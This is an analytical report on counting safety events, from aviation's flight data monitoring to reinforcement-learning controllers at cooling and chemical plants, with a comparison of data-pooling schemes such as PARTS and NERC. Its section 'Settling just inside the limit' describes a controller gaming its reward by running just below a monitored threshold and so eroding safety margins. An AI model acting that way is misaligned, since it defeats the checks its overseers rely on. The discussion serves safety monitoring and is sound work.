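Lower altitude limits for resolution advisories could reduce the blind spot, and the NTSB also recommended that the FAA study whether they would be safe. In simulations of the accident, a newer collision avoidance system that could issue advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. If airlines adopted lower limits, their recordings would also show conflicts that TCAS now leaves out, and the resolution advisory rate would rise even if flying were no more dangerous.

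The clearest changes so far have been to the traffic. The FAA said in March 2025 that it was permanently closing the part of Route 4 near the airport and checking the Gulf Coast and eight areas with charted helicopter routes. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Formalizes Permanent Restrictions for Aircraft in Reagan National Airport* describes a January 2026 rule that keeps helicopters out of certain areas near the airport unless they are on essential operations. In March 2026, the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace nationwide, so controllers there must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart.

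According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), the FAA also cut the airport's hourly arrival limit from 36 to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staff. The agency is replacing its separate safety management systems with one, which might make it harder for one branch to ignore what another has found.

Progress on the data has been slower. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in February 2026 that the FAA had started to evaluate its data but still hadn't produced a simple definition of a close call. WTOP News' *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports her complaint in July that many of the serious safety gaps remained.

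The Army has agreed to the route closure and the end of visual separation, and the FAA says non-essential military helicopter flights near the airport have stopped. In 2025 the Army also changed its reporting system so that every report goes to the unit's safety officer, who has to respond. But Price gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for full compliance with the Army's wider safety management system.

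Congress has not agreed on a law. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it failed in the House, which passed its own ALERT Act in April 2026. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating a bill that would require aircraft to receive the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB's simulation suggests that receiving these signals could have given the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before the collision. The requirement would help pilots avoid individual collisions, but it wouldn't make anyone analyse the encounters afterwards.

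On 18 November 2026, the National Academies published a review requested by Congress, with 25 recommendations. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the review found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to identify new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked. The Army's risk assessment for the accident flight had not explicitly listed a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. The committee wants the FAA to publish an assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before Congress allows more flights there. It also plans a second report, which will cover earlier close calls with military aircraft.

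The FAA could check whether its corrections worked by counting close encounters before and after it closed the helicopter route and ended visual separation. It would use the same definition of a close encounter for both periods and adjust for the reduced number of helicopters and arrivals.

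## What would an exceedance be for an AI controller running infrastructure?

The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it couldn't tell whether Washington was worse than other airports. A company that runs many plants with AI controllers would have the same problem unless it first decided what to count. Plants that already use such controllers are a good guide, because their engineers have had to choose limits for the software and arrange a backup for when it fails.

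### Where learned controllers already run plants

Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, often in a simulator, and learns which ones earn the best score. One of the longest public records of such a controller in use comes from a chemical plant in Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a distillation column where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS Materials trained a controller on a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. In January 2022 the company let the controller move the valves itself, and it ran for 35 days without operators taking over. It has been in routine use for more than four years.

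The manager who presented ENEOS's project said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS put fixed limits on the controller's commands and kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks. Operators can also switch back to ordinary control.

Yokogawa (2025) reports a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers together run the unit that removes acid gas. They work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Yokogawa says operators now intervene much less often, but it gives no figure, and the evaluation was still under way.

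Cooling is the other main use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and a commercial building. Every five minutes, the software chose which chillers to run and what temperatures to aim for. It had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements, and the building's management system could alter a command that failed a safety check. The two sites used 9% and 13% less energy than under the rule-based controller. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data center, with energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits.

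Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes applying reinforcement learning to its data centers' environmental controls. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, says it is extending its controllers across the liquid-cooled data centers of the cloud company CoreWeave. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), Honeywell introduced software agents in October 2026 that are meant to coordinate whole buildings, with a pilot at an NVIDIA campus.

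It is hard to tell how common any of this is. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes AI as increasingly used for data center cooling, but *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centers as still at an early stage. Published accounts of learned controllers running power grids or waterworks day to day are harder to find, so applying the method there requires inference.

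Nearly all these results come from the companies that built or own the controllers. The clean records are also short. By the calculation used for the Bedford crew, a controller with 2,000 hours without a violation could have a rate as high as one every 667 hours, or about one every four weeks. After four years without a problem at ENEOS, the rate there could be as high as one about every 16 months. An operator, like an airline, therefore needs to count events that happen more often than accidents.

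### Four events to count

The limits and fallbacks at these plants suggest four kinds of event.

| Event | Example at a cooling plant | Nearest airline counterpart | Does anyone count it already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excursion beyond an operating limit | Supply water stays above 30°C for five minutes | Excess speed on approach | Yes, in process plants and in the trials by Luo and colleagues |
| Protective intervention | A limiter changes a command, or a trip stops a chiller | Resolution advisory | Yes, in process plants |
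| Skipped self-test | A new version takes over before anyone has checked that it can hand control back | Missing control check before takeoff | For conventional safety equipment |
| Operator override | An operator switches the plant back to its old rules | Go-around | In part: ENEOS reported none in the first 35 days |

An excursion should be defined the way an exceedance is in flight, including an equivalent of the phase of flight, such as a plant's operating mode. Some chiller plants switch to "free cooling" in cold weather, letting the water lose heat without running the chillers. Luo and colleagues found that a plant's limits and behaviour can differ a good deal between the two modes. They also excluded the two hours after each change of controller, because the previous controller's choices were still affecting the plant. That made sense for measuring energy savings, but a safety program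 should keep and label those hours, since handovers may be risky.

In the trials, the learned controller and the old rules ran the same plant on alternate days, so the team could check a limit by comparing the two, an option airlines don't have. At times both crossed the same limit, which showed that it was too tight, and the team corrected it with Trane, which supplied the old controller.

A protective intervention occurs when an independent safeguard, such as a trip, a limiter or a fallback controller, has to act. Interventions can reveal problems that don't show up as excursions. If a limiter corrects every bad command, the water stays cool and the excursion count stays at zero, even if the controller issues more bad commands every month. This matters because correcting commands works well. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a design in which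 correcting commands, combined with training on examples, reduced thermal violations far more than penalties during training did.

The operator needs to count trips and limiter corrections separately, because a limiter may trim a command slightly many times a day, while a trip shuts equipment down. The operator also needs to know when each safeguard is switched off. The record of collision alerts at Washington looked reassuring partly because the software suppressed alerts close to the ground, and a limiter that is inactive in one operating mode would leave a similar gap in the record.

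A self-test could send the limiter a command it ought to reject, or hand control to the old rules for a minute. Another could compare two temperature sensors, as Luo and colleagues did. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be about as warm as the water in the shared pipe, so a growing difference between the two readings means that one sensor is drifting. Software won't skip a test out of habit, but an engineer tired of failed tests may disable one and colleagues may get used to working without it, which would be practical drift among the engineers. Counting these omissions is a proposal, supported mainly by the Bedford crash.

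An override, like a go-around, may show good judgement. A manager who treated overrides as failures would encourage operators to leave the controller alone even when they doubted it. A falling number of overrides is therefore ambiguous. The drop in interventions at Fadhili could mean that the controllers work well, that the operators have stopped checking them, or both.

### What process plants already do

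Oil refineries and chemical plants have counted the first two kinds of event for years. After the Texas City explosion, the American Petroleum Institute wrote Recommended Practice 754, a four-tier standard for measuring process safety. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of hazardous material. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safeguards, including excursions beyond safe operating limits and demands on safety systems, such as a trip or relief valve that had to act. Tier 4 covers how well the plant keeps up its routines, such as inspecting safety equipment on time, and is the closest match for a skipped self-test.

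Goteti writes in *KPIs for installed SIS* that Tiers 1 and 2 suit public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use within a site. Plants have not always found Tiers 3 and 4 easy to use. Chemical Processing reports that people asked for more guidance on choosing indicators for these tiers when the institute revised the standard.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how close to danger a reading must get before it counts as an exceedance. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives the usual order of limits. A rising temperature leaves the normal operating window, sets off an alarm, then reaches the trip point and finally the design limit. Counting alarms gives many mild events and counting trips a few serious ones, much like an airline's two grades of exceedance.

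Counting exceedances is well established, and it works the same way whether a person or a learned controller chose the valve position. The claim that the counts would warn of accidents caused by learned controllers is an inference.

### What to record

A plant's control system already stores most of its sensor readings. To explain an event under a learned controller, an investigator would need more.

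| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Readings from every plant, on synchronised clocks | To find excursions and see which plants had them together |
| The command the controller chose and the command the equipment received | To find interventions, since a difference means that a safeguard acted |
| Which controller was in charge | To calculate exposure |
| The controller's version, including its trained model and settings | To tell which software made the decision |
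| The limits in force, and who changed them | To avoid mistaking a new limit for new behaviour |
| Self-tests completed, failed and missed | To count omissions |
| Each override and the operator's reason | To separate doubts about the controller from routine maintenance |
| Weather, load and equipment out of service | To compare like with like |
| The controller's predictions, and whether it was experimenting | To reconstruct the decision |

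The last item matters because some controllers experiment. The one in the cooling trials occasionally chose an action partly at random to learn from the result. An excursion after such an action is a reason to restrict the experiments, while one after an ordinary action means the controller rated the wrong action as best.

An AI controller can change versions too often for anyone to calculate an event rate for each one. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, and a company that did this separately at 200 plants would have about 6,000 versions a month. The record therefore has to distinguish daily retraining from the less frequent changes engineers make to the program, its settings or its limits.

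Exposure also needs care, because the intervention rate can fall when operators switch the learned controller off at difficult times. The natural denominator is the hours the controller was in charge. If 200 plants run under it all month, that is about 146,000 plant-hours, and 60 interventions give a rate of 0.41 per 1,000 hours. Suppose half the interventions happen in the hottest tenth of the hours, and operators start switching to the old rules at those times. The remaining 30 interventions are spread over about 131,000 hours, so the rate falls to 0.23 although the controller hasn't changed. A rise in the override count would explain the drop.

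### A fleet of 200 cooling plants

Suppose a company has 200 cooling plants with learned controllers and expects 60 protective interventions a month across them. Each plant would average 3.6 a year, too few for its own staff to notice a moderate change, but the fleet would produce enough for a monthly chart.

If the interventions are independent, the standard deviation of the monthly total is √60, or about 7.7. A rise from 60 to 75 adds 15 a month, so the expected excess reaches two standard deviations in about one month. This is faster than the airline's five months because the fleet has three times as many events and a slightly larger proportional rise.

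Now suppose that interventions come in simultaneous groups of four, because the same fault affects four plants at once. As with an airline's batches of exceedances, this doubles the standard deviation without changing the average. In general, for groups of g, the time n in months satisfies

15n = 2√(60gn), so n = 4 × 60g/15² ≈ 1.07g

| Plants affected at once | Standard deviation of monthly total | Months for the rise to reach two standard deviations |
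|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 34.6 | 21 |

The wait grows in proportion to group size. With groups of 20, the company might wait almost two years, so its 200 plants would give it little more information than ten independent ones.

### One fault in many plants

In a 2024 report, the National Academies call a change in aviation transformative if existing safety methods can't simply be adjusted or extended to cover it. Identical software may be such a change for flight data monitoring. Two airline crews who share a bad habit won't make the same mistake in the same minute, but two hundred copies of a program could if they all received the same update or the same bad weather forecast.

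No public record shows how large such groups would be in practice. Luo and colleagues used the same algorithm at both sites but trained each model on local data, so the two models might have failed in different circumstances. A company that installed one trained model everywhere would run a greater risk of its sites failing in the same circumstances.

Simultaneous faults make a trend harder to see, but they are easy to detect directly. If the fleet's 60 interventions were independent, four or more would fall in the same clock hour about once in 60 years. Monitoring for such groups would reveal a shared fault the first time it occurred, without needing a trend. The company should also count the groups and record their size. Fifteen groups of four and twelve groups of five both make 60 interventions, but in the second pattern faults are reaching more plants.

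A heat wave, like a software fault, could cause interventions at many plants at once. The company could compare them with plants in the same weather that run a different version of the software or the old rules. If those plants had no trouble, the software is the likelier cause.

### When the controller changes

An airline's pilots change gradually, so this year's exceedance rate describes mostly the same people as last year's, but a software update can replace an AI controller overnight. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how a new version of the ENEOS controller went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Comparing the months before and after would have meant comparing two different controllers, in a plant that the maintenance had also changed.

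When an airline changes its definition of an exceedance, it can keep its trend line comparable by applying the new definition to old recordings. Replaying old readings through a new controller is less useful. It shows the new version's first command, but if that command differs from the old version's, the plant would have responded differently and the later readings no longer apply. The company could count how many of those first commands the limiter would have changed, but not how many excursions would have followed.

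*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a set of test problems for controllers of liquid-cooled data centers, proposes a "shadow mode" with the same strength and weakness. The new controller receives live readings and calculates commands, but the system only logs these commands and compares them with those of the controller in charge. This is a low-risk way to find bad commands before an update.

The company could then install the update at half its plants. If the new version causes a quarter more interventions, that half would average 37.5 a month against 30 in the other half. The difference would take about four months to reach two standard deviations, compared with one month if the company updated every plant and relied on its old average. However, seasonal changes would affect both halves, and a serious fault would reach only 100 plants. Airlines can rarely run such a clean comparison, which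 gives the AI-run fleet an advantage. The cooling trials used a version of this standard design, alternating controllers by day.

The fleet's total rate is still worth plotting across all versions because it can show whether the safeguards are acting more often than they did three years ago, although it can't show whether one version is worse than the last.

### Settling just inside the limit

Pilots may fly to avoid triggering the monitoring software if an exceedance costs them money. A controller trained to save energy is rewarded for approaching the limit, because chillers usually do less work when the supply water is warmer. A penalty that applies only above 30°C does not discourage it from running at 29.9°C rather than 27°C.

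The cooling trials show how this could happen without a penalty. Before choosing a command, the software predicted the highest or lowest value each limited measurement would reach, using several neural networks. For an upper limit, it discarded any command for which

average prediction + α × spread of the predictions > limit

where α is a number that sets how cautious it is. If the average prediction is 29.6°C, the spread is 0.3°C and α is 2, the total is 30.2°C, so the software rejects the command. If more training brings the networks into closer agreement and the spread falls to 0.1°C, the total is 29.8°C and the same command passes. The safety margin shrinks as the networks agree more, and they can all agree and be wrong.

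People can also use up the margin that better control creates. Phaidra says its controller reduces the temperature overshoot after a sudden jump in computing load by 75–80%, which lets data centers safely raise their water temperature. Suppose the water was supplied at 25°C and peaked at 29°C after a jump. If the controller cuts that 4°C rise to 1°C, the operator could supply water at 28°C and have the same peak. The exceedance count would be zero both before and after the change. But if a pump failure heats the water by 4°C before anyone can respond, the peak would now be 32°C instead of 29°C.

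Phaidra reports the smaller overshoot from its own tests. The loss of margin in a pump failure is an inference. The trade may still be worthwhile, since the old margin wasted energy and existed largely to absorb the overshoot.

The best protection is to record how close each plant comes to its limits, using routine measurements like those airlines take from every flight. These would immediately show the move from 25°C to 28°C. The company can also keep its monitoring thresholds out of the controller's training, which would seem unfair to a pilot but isn't unfair to software. This helps only up to a point, because engineers who adjust the controller until the monthly exceedance count falls are training it on the thresholds by hand.

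### Asking the controller what happened

When an airline finds a strange approach, its gatekeeper can phone the captain, who may say they were distracted or misunderstood an instruction. The kind of controller used in the cooling trials can't explain its actions in this way.

Engineers can put software back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which no airline can do with a captain. Luo and colleagues used this kind of sensitivity analysis on their model and found that its predictions often depended only on the current state of the plant and not on the proposed command. The old rules had issued much the same commands day after day, so the model could predict the training data well without learning what the commands did. That would have made it a poor basis for choosing between commands.

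The team turned engineers' knowledge into tests that the model had to pass before it took control. In their data, for example, running two chillers used more power than running one when the building needed little cooling, but less when it needed a lot. A test could check that the model predicts both. The team demonstrated such tests as a way to find faults before deployment. Using them to explain an excursion afterwards would be a modest extension, provided the company has kept the exact version of the model and the readings it received.

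A replay can't supply facts that no sensor recorded. If a contractor left a valve half closed, the controller's decision may look reasonable in every test. The people at the plant can explain what happened with the valve, and why they overrode the controller or disabled a test, so they would need some of the protection that airlines give their pilots.

### When a month is too long

Many airlines review their exceedances monthly, which suits slow changes in how crews fly. Problems can develop much faster in some plants. In the data centers Phaidra describes, the computing load can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while conventional cooling control takes three to five minutes to respond. In a simulation in the magazine PTQ, a system running steadily at 230°C loses its spray water. The temperature rises quickly, on a scale of minutes, and the trip has to act before the pipe wall reaches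 280°C.

NASA researchers have a similar worry about aviation. *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, by Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues, describes how staff now gather data from separate systems, compare the findings and pass them through a series of review boards. The paper proposes a system that would monitor operations, assess risk and respond "in time", meaning early enough to prevent harm.

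One cited study looked for early signs of engine trouble in flight data and found them about 30 flights before one engine shut down in the air, about 20 flights before another shut down because of vibration, and four or five flights before an engine fire. For an aircraft that makes five flights a day, that is about six days, four days and one day of warning. A monthly review would probably miss all three, and a weekly one could easily miss them too, but a daily check would have a chance of catching each. The three cases were selected after the event, and the wider system is still a concept, so they show that such warnings can exist but not how often a daily check would raise false alarms.

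For AI-run plants, it is best to match the speed of each check to the speed of the hazard. Trips and limiters have to handle hazards that develop within seconds or minutes. An automatic hourly or daily check can look for groups of interventions and missed self-tests, and the monthly rate can show slow change. If the hourly check found the same fault at several plants, it could return them to their old rules. It might have to do so in stages, because hundreds of controllers switching at once could disturb a power grid, for example.

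Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that faster checks carry a risk. As people come to trust such a system, they may gradually start accepting every action it recommends, whatever the circumstances. The company could watch for this by recording how often its staff reject a recommendation. If they went from rejecting one in ten to rejecting none, the company would need to find out whether the recommendations had improved or the staff had stopped checking them.

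## Who could pool such data across operators of AI controllers?

A company with 200 cooling plants can look for trends in its own records, but the owner of a single plant may see only three or four protective interventions a year, too few to reveal trends without pooling data with other owners. There is no public sign that anyone pools ordinary operating data from AI controllers at power, cooling or water plants. Several existing programs could serve as models, and the one most like ASIAS is for cars.

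### A version of ASIAS for cars

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, or PARTS, brings US carmakers together with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, they began exploring how to adapt ASIAS in 2017 and formed PARTS a year later. They use it to study driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Carmakers join voluntarily, may leave at any time and pay nothing, because the Department of Transportation covers the cost. Tim Czapp, then the industry's co-chair, said in an announcement from MITRE that there were few, if any, other working examples of data sharing in car safety.

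MITRE holds the data for PARTS, as it does for ASIAS. PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) lists 11 participating carmakers, including Toyota, Ford and General Motors but not Tesla. The government sees only aggregate results, while each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) explains that, as a further protection, a class of vehicle must include models from at least three companies. Minivans just qualify, with one model each from Honda, Stellantis and Toyota. If Honda subtracted its own figures from the total, as in the earlier airline example, it would be left with only a combined figure for the other two.

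For a study completed in January 2025, carmakers listed the features on 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched the list with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for the 2015–2017 models to 52% for the 2021–2023 models. The reduction was only 9% for the version that detects pedestrians and cyclists. MITRE later reported that emergency braking on the newest models cut rear-end crashes with injuries by nearly 60%.

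PARTS had no mileage data for these vehicles, so it used the number of times they were struck from behind to account for how much people drove them. That number goes up the more a vehicle is on the road, and emergency braking should have little effect on it.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked this substitute against real mileage. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, some from dealer visits and some sent by the vehicles. The table shows the raw counts and the rates they imply.

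| | With emergency braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes into the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Times struck from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Crashes into the vehicle ahead per 100 million miles | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Crashes into the vehicle ahead per 100 times struck | 23.5 | 49.6 |

The raw rate is 58% lower with emergency braking when calculated per mile, and 53% lower when calculated per time struck. After the analysts adjusted for differences such as model year and state, the reductions were 50% and 48%. The close agreement suggests that times struck can substitute for miles, at least for this feature.

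The study also found that a pool needs very little data to get a usable denominator for crash rates. Estimates of a vehicle's mileage were generally off by less than 500 miles even when the odometer readings were two years apart, so nobody had to share records of individual trips. Operators of AI controllers could start with monthly totals of controller hours and interventions. But even a large pool can have too few events. Vehicles without lane-keeping features had only 773 relevant crashes. The study estimated that these features reduced crashes by 13%, but the plausible range ran from 40% fewer crashes to 25% more.

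In the 2026 study, PARTS looked for conditions in which the features might help less. Suppose 40% of all vehicles that hit the one in front have emergency braking, but on icy roads the figure is 50%. That would suggest the feature prevents a smaller share of these crashes on ice. PARTS found similar patterns for emergency braking on curves, on wintry surfaces and with older drivers, and for pedestrian detection when the person struck was aged 15 to 19. These patterns need further investigation because the data don't show whether a feature was switched on during the crash.

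PARTS therefore has a denominator for calculating rates, but the events it counts are still crashes. When emergency braking prevents a collision, nobody files a police report, so the pooled data include no count of such interventions. PARTS wants to measure the miles people drive with each feature engaged and is exploring the use of data that vehicles transmit, which would bring it closer to flight data monitoring.

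### What compulsory reports leave out

NHTSA also runs a compulsory scheme, the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The companies it names must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them, and lesser crashes of automated vehicles by the middle of the next month. The reports are public, apart from personal details and a few items that a company may claim as confidential.

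Filing these reports costs companies fairly little. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that about 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours. That would come to about $2.4 million in labor, or $22,000 per company.

However, the companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the public data. If one company has 40 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 10 in 5 million, the first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate.

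The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, also told the agency that data without vehicle numbers or mileage are of limited use. NHTSA declined to add mileage in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that the order is an early warning of defects and isn't designed for comparing technologies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to collect near misses and successful automated interventions, because they would add to the reporting burden.

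This is a reasonable position for a regulator looking for defects, since a single crash can reveal one. But it means the order can't show whether a company's safety margin is shrinking. The reports are also hard to use for research. IIHS set aside 25% of the records it studied because they involved manual driving, happened off public roads or weren't crashes. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes as milder than those human drivers usually report to police, which left about one record in six.

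The order has another weakness that a scheme for AI controllers could easily repeat. A company has to report a crash only once it has learned of it, and some companies learn of many more crashes than others. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. A plant operator that improved its logging would look worse for the same reason. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report incidents.

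### Counting events on the grid

The electricity industry has both kinds of reporting. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Under its standard EOP-004, companies must promptly report certain events, such as a large utility's loss of 300 megawatts or more of customer demand for at least 15 minutes. Like an exceedance, this event is defined by a threshold and a minimum duration, but a loss that large is already a serious disturbance.

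NERC also collects data on protection systems, which disconnect a line or generator when they detect a fault. Companies report how often these systems operated and how often they misoperated, either by disconnecting equipment needlessly or by failing to disconnect it. The misoperation rate, which is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations, is the closest existing counterpart to an intervention rate for AI-run plants.

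This rate can fall even when the grid is being controlled worse, because its denominator is the number of times protection systems operate. Suppose they operate 1,000 times in a year and 70 of those are misoperations, a rate of 7%. If poor control then caused another 1,000 faults, and the protection handled all of them correctly, the rate would fall to 3.5%. A pool for AI controllers would therefore need to include hours of operation too.

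### What exists for AI

MITRE also runs a voluntary scheme for AI incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that an organisation that submits an incident joins a group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. This resembles a data pool, whose members contribute to learn from each other. However, a single incident can be enough to join, and members don't have to supply anything about normal operation.

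The scheme was designed mainly for security. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) lists the attacker, the affected system and how the incident was detected as useful details. It bases its reporting format on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats. The format would suit an attack on a plant's controller, but if a controller slowly raised the water temperature to save energy, there would be no attacker and perhaps no identifiable incident. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing of information about both attacks and failures.

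Legal reporting duties also focus on serious harm. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to report serious incidents. These include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which providers will have to report within two days. The high-risk category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller designed to save energy might not count as a safety component, so the duty might not cover it.

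California requires the developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a controller trained on one building's cooling records would use. Outside investigations of incidents at AI laboratories can provide more detail than a reporting form, but they depend on access granted by the company, and each covers a single event.

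The table compares these schemes with aviation's.

| Scheme | What it collects | Participation | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS | Recordings of ordinary flights, and safety reports | Voluntary | Flights |
| PARTS | Crashes, vehicle features and some mileage | Voluntary | Miles, or times struck from behind |
| Standing General Order | Crashes with automation in use | Compulsory | None |
| NERC event reports | Large disturbances and threats | Compulsory | None |
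| NERC protection data | Operations and misoperations | Compulsory | Protection operations |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Attacks and failures | Voluntary | None |
| EU, California and New York AI laws | Serious incidents | Compulsory | None |

ASIAS is the only one of these schemes that collects detailed records of ordinary operation. The AI schemes could reveal an unusual failure sooner than a monthly rate would and warn other operators about it. But without a measure of total operation to divide failures by, they can't show whether AI systems are becoming less safe.

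### Who would hold the data?

A supplier that runs controllers for many customers may already have a pool of sorts, because it can see data from all their plants. It is well placed to notice a shared fault but has a commercial reason to play it down. So an independent organisation would need to receive at least the basic totals directly from the plants. MITRE has experience pooling airline flight data, and for power plants NERC already has the industry's data systems. But NERC also enforces standards, so operators might not want to give it more than the rules require.

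Anonymity is harder when there are few suppliers. Suppose three suppliers contribute to a pool, but one accounts for 90% of the controller hours. The pool meets the three-company minimum and publishes a rate of 0.41 interventions per 1,000 hours. Even if the other two had no interventions, the large supplier's rate would be at most 0.46, so the published figure gives a good idea of its performance.

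It may be better to keep plant operators anonymous but show members the results for each supplier. ASIAS does something similar when it studies a particular aircraft type without identifying the airline. Suppliers would probably resist, since a bad figure could reduce their sales. But an operator that sees only an industry average can't tell whether its own software is at fault.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they may seem, because whoever runs the pool needs to know only which plants run the same version of a controller, not how it works. Each plant could submit a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. Plants with identical software would have the same fingerprint, which would reveal nothing useful about the model. PARTS similarly replaces vehicle identification numbers with codes before it links records.

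Attackers could also misuse plant data. Detailed recordings might reveal how fast a data center overheats or when a limiter is inactive, and a pool would put this information about many sites in one place. Operators could reduce the risk by calculating their own counts and sending only totals, but then analysts couldn't go back to the recordings with a new question. As a compromise, operators could keep the recordings on their own servers and let analysts query them there, as ASIAS did at first.

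### Agreeing on what to count and what to do about it

NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The definition is deliberately broad and objective so that companies don't have to judge for themselves what qualifies. An intervention needs a similar definition. If one operator counts every time a limiter trims a command by 0.1°C and another counts only full shutdowns, their rates won't be comparable.

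Plants also differ more than airliners do. Water at 30°C may be too warm for one data center and normal for another, so a pool can't set a single temperature limit. It could count excursions beyond each plant's own design limit, but then an operator could lower its rate by choosing a looser limit. To prevent this, operators could report their limits along with the counts, and someone independent could check any change to them. Operators would also need to agree on data formats. In the carmakers' mileage data, companies used different field names and took readings at different intervals, and only 44% of the crash-involved vehicles in the study had usable mileage.

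Airlines shared their data only after the FAA promised not to use them for enforcement, except in criminal or deliberate cases. No single regulator could make the same promise to operators of AI controllers, because different agencies oversee power stations, chemical plants and waterworks. A data center whose cooling water gets too warm may not have broken any safety law. Its owner might worry more about lawsuits from customers, and protection from those would require legislation or contract terms.

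Any immunity would need exceptions for falsified records and for safeguards knowingly disabled without authority. It should probably also exclude an operator that ignored a specific warning from the pool, since otherwise membership would protect companies that did nothing. But a cautious lawyer might then advise a company not to join, and the company would never receive such warnings. Giving members a reasonable deadline to respond would make the risk of joining easier to accept.

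Warnings also have to reach the right people. Before the Potomac collision, the FAA had no routine way to tell helicopter crews that they had triggered an alert in an airliner. If a fault appears at four plants, whoever runs the pool should tell those plants, the supplier and every other operator with the same version. Publishing the incident isn't enough, because the report may not identify the version. Under the Standing General Order, a company may claim that its automation version is confidential, so the owner of a similar vehicle might not learn that the report concerns the same software. With a private register of the version each plant uses, the people running the pool could contact the affected plants without publishing anything.

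Finally, somebody has to act on what the pool finds. PARTS leaves this to its members, who can use the results within their own companies. Under the Standing General Order, NHTSA can investigate a defect and have unsafe vehicles repaired or taken off the road. A pool for AI controllers could start with a weaker power, by requiring a named body to answer every warning in writing, with reasons, by a set date. This wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but it would leave a record, which the Washington controllers' proposals to move the helicopter route apparently did not.

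### Should sharing be voluntary?

The strongest argument for voluntary sharing is that it can produce better data. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under its compulsory order and has declined to add it. But carmakers gave mileage for 8.6 million vehicles to the voluntary program that NHTSA co-chairs, knowing that the government would see only aggregates. Companies also explain their data more willingly when the purpose isn't to find them at fault. In the 1990s, the manager of the FAA's trial argued that a mandate would lead airlines to do the minimum.

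Voluntary programs don't cover every company, however. Tesla is not on the 2025 list of PARTS members, whereas NHTSA can name any manufacturer in its order. The members also control what PARTS studies, because it makes decisions by consensus, with one vote for each of its 11 carmakers and one for NHTSA. If each of the 12 had an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposed study, there would be about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one objection. Studies that might embarrass a member are the most likely to draw one. PARTS also depends on federal money, which a future budget could remove.

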